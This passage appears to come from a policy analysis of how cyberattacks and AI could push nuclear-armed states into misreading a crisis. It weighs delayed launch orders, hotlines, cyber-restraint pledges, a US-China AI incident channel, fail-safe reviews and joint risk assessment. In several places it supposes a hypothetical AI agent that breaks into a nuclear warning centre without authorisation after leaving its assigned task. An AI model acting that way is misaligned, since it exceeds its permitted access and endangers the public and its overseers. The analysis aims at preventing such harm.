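Independent checks need time and unusual skills. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend keeping a list of specialists, trained in both cyber defence and nuclear systems, whom the government could recall quickly. In the main scenario, one of these specialists might have noticed within an hour that the spying software was two months old. Secrecy makes them hard to find and train, because few employers outside government can give them experience with the real equipment.

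### More time to decide

The study group debated an option called "decide under attack". A president warned of incoming missiles could order a nuclear response that would take effect only after a set time, such as ten hours, and perhaps only if someone had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order.

This would reduce the chance that a misreading ends in a strike, which the earlier illustrative example put at 5%. It wouldn't change any figure in the table above, because the leader would still have misread the events.

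Supporters in the group thought the option would also strengthen deterrence, because the response would still follow a real attack. Opponents feared that a president might give a delayed order too readily, that a cancellation might not reach the forces, or that news of the order might leak and provoke an attack. The president might also die before the delay ended, leaving an order that nobody clearly had the authority to change. The group did not settle the argument. The objection about cancellation seems especially serious if someone has already broken into the command system.

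### Hotlines and promises of restraint

A hotline is cheap and could prevent the exchange of alerts in the main scenario if it worked and one leader called the other before 06:30. In one of the study group's scenarios, Russian commanders try to ask their American counterparts about an unlikely missile warning, but the lines they rely on are down. The hotline therefore belongs on the dependency map, along with the power and telecoms it needs at both ends.

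The leader also has to believe what the rival says. In the main scenario, the rival can truthfully deny causing the blackout. But if it also denies the spying that staff have just discovered, the leader has good reason to doubt both denials. Admitting to the spying would make its denial about the blackout more believable, though few governments would want to do that on a call with an adversary.

Wan, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, suggests adding advance notification and regular exchanges of information. He also wants states to discuss which actions each considers escalatory. If the two invented states had explained beforehand that each moves its mobile launchers whenever the other raises its alert level, the leader might have found the movement on day 12 less alarming.

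States could also promise not to carry out cyber operations against each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The main difficulty is verification, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call "essentially impossible". An inspector would need to see inside one state's secret networks and the other's secret tools. Agreement would be hard to reach anyway, because many of the same systems serve conventional forces, and a state at war would want to attack those.

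They still see some value in a promise that nobody can check. If both states had made it, a leader who found an intruder might more readily suspect a non-state group. This would help in the variant where an AI agent breaks in without a state directing it. In the main scenario it could make things worse, because the rival did install the software, and finding it would reveal a broken promise. The states would also have to decide whether the promise covers spying. A ban limited to sabotage would permit the intrusion that alarms the leader, while a wider ban would require states to give up intelligence they value highly.

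### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two countries also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), largely match, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

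The White House didn't explain who would run the channel or which incidents would count, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the agent variant, an agent that enters the warning centre without damaging anything would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings,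 said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Reporting could take too long in a crisis. In the illustrative timetable, staff find the agent at 04:00 and the leader raises the alert at 06:30, so the company would have two and a half hours to notice what its agent had done, tell its government and have the message passed on. In the variant as written, the company is in a third country, so a channel between two states might not reach it.

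The channel would probably not help in the main scenario. The hackers used an AI model to prepare the blackout, but neither side knows that at 08:00, so neither would think of the blackout as an AI incident.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a government that reports an agent in one of its networks also reveals that the agent could get in. Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The governments planned their next exchange for November 2026.

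### What fail-safe reviews examine

A country can conduct a fail-safe review of its own nuclear systems without a rival's cooperation. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) describes possible safeguards ranging from changes in how a president authorises nuclear use to devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch.

Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led the best-known American review, which reported in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), her committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and reliably carry out a genuine order. To stay independent, the committee heard from outside experts, used "red teams" that looked for weaknesses as an opponent would, and considered dissenting views.

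Andreasen counts more than 50 steps that came out of the review, but most of its findings remain classified. The best-documented result is the coded locks for missile submarines, which the Navy apparently finished installing in 1996 or 1997. NTI found little public information on what happened to the recommendations about command and communications, so outsiders can't judge how well the review improved these systems, which matter most in the invented case.

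In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered a new review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, according to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022). The review finished in 2024 and Congress was briefed on it, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, which does not give the review's findings. The review ended well over a year before an AI model first completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an office network.

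In September 2026, Isabelle Williams called for AI-informed reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Her article, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, argues that AI may have undermined some assumptions behind earlier reviews:

- systems behave largely as their designers intended;
- human judgement stays at the centre of decisions;
- engineers can test a technology well enough before using it.

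Williams recommends that reviewers look beyond NC3 to AI used in intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to leaders. In the invented case, the review would then include the software that writes the leader's briefing, even though it doesn't control any weapons. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches don't cover that software. She also warns that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both groups.

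NTI campaigned for the 2022 mandate, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much reviews achieve. Still, the assumption about testing looks weak for AI. A reviewer can inspect a lock and expect it to work the same way next year, but a supplier may replace an AI model a month after the review. Reviewers would have to specify which changes require another test.

#### Do the reviews cover civilian power and water?

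Neither the scope that NTI quotes nor Williams's call for AI-informed reviews mentions civilian utilities. A reviewer who asked whether a warning centre was reliable could reasonably ask about its electricity, but the quoted scope doesn't require anyone to trace the centre's supplies back to the grid company or the water plant.

Reviewers could cover them without inspecting every power station in the country. For each nuclear function, they could ask how long it would last without mains power, water or telecoms, and who supplies each. They would need to interview only the suppliers whose failure could stop the function during a plausible outage. In the invented country, these would include the water plant.

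Findings also have to lead to repairs. The defence act for fiscal year 2018 required two American military commands to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command every year. Breaking Defense later described a bill that would require the Pentagon to give Congress a schedule and a budget for acting on the first assessment. Lawmakers seem to have doubted that the assessment alone would be enough.

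Each state can review its own systems without a treaty. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. States are willing to examine themselves honestly because the reviews are secret, but that secrecy also means the reviews do little to reassure their rivals.

### Working together without pooling secrets

No single organisation has all the information that a joint assessment needs.

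| Who | What they know | Why they may not share it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What their models can do, and signs of misuse or of agents leaving their tasks | Customers' privacy, legal liability and competition |
| Utilities | How long backups last, who supplies them and how quickly staff install security fixes | Attackers could use the details, and regulators might penalise the company |
| Militaries | Which nuclear functions depend on which sites, and how warnings reach leaders | Secrecy laws |
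| Intelligence agencies | Who is probably behind an intrusion, and how long it has lasted | Sharing could expose their sources |

The teams can contribute estimates without sharing the underlying evidence. They first agree on exact definitions of the events, including what counts as a crisis. Otherwise, the grid team might count any diplomatic dispute while the warning team counts only a threat of war, and multiplying their estimates would be meaningless. Each team then works in its own secure setting and sends a coordinator a probability, a range and a reason that it has cleared for release. The grid team, for example, can estimate the chance of a blackout at the base without naming a substation.

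This method works less well for the links between events. In the illustrative model, the annual chance of misreading ranges from 0.031% to 0.106%, depending on how often intrusions and blackouts happen in the same crisis. Neither team can narrow that range with its own data. A few people with clearance could compare the two teams' lists of suppliers and known attackers and report only whether the lists overlap. Cryptographic methods can also compare the lists while revealing only the entries they share.

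An AI developer may sometimes be the first to see a link between two attacks. If the same user asked a model for help with a power company's network and then with a military supplier's, neither victim would know about the other, but the developer might have records of both conversations. It would have no such records if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

Wan, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, recommends including companies in national security discussions, partly because they may be drawn into a conflict, as SpaceX was in Ukraine. A government could apply this to a joint assessment by giving each company a named contact before a crisis, so that an engineer who notices something unusual at night knows whom to call.

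The finished assessment may also contain secrets that none of its parts did. For example, if it found that the warning centre fails after 108 hours without the grid, an attacker who read it would know how long to keep the power off. The public version can give the ranking of safeguards and the broad ranges, with the specific times in a classified annex.

### A checklist for the reviewer

Someone who didn't write the assessment should review it before a government acts on it. The reviewer can ask:

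- Does it state what each function depends on? Pick one function and trace its power, water and telecoms back through two suppliers.
- Has it counted anything twice? Routes to the same outcome may overlap, and a single calculation should cover all the safeguards a government plans to use together.
- Do the defenders ever succeed? If they never stop or slow the attack in any scenario, the probabilities are probably too high.
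- Does every estimate have a range, and does the final figure reflect those ranges? Look for places where the experts disagreed and an average has hidden it.
- Which assumption matters most, and how far would it have to change to alter the recommendation? In the invented case, the size of the risk depends mainly on how often a leader misreads both events together, while the ranking of safeguards depends more on how often one event misleads the leader alone.
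- When will the authors revise it? AI is changing fast enough that the estimates of uplift need a new look at least twice a year, and immediately after any confirmed case of AI helping an attacker shut down a real plant.
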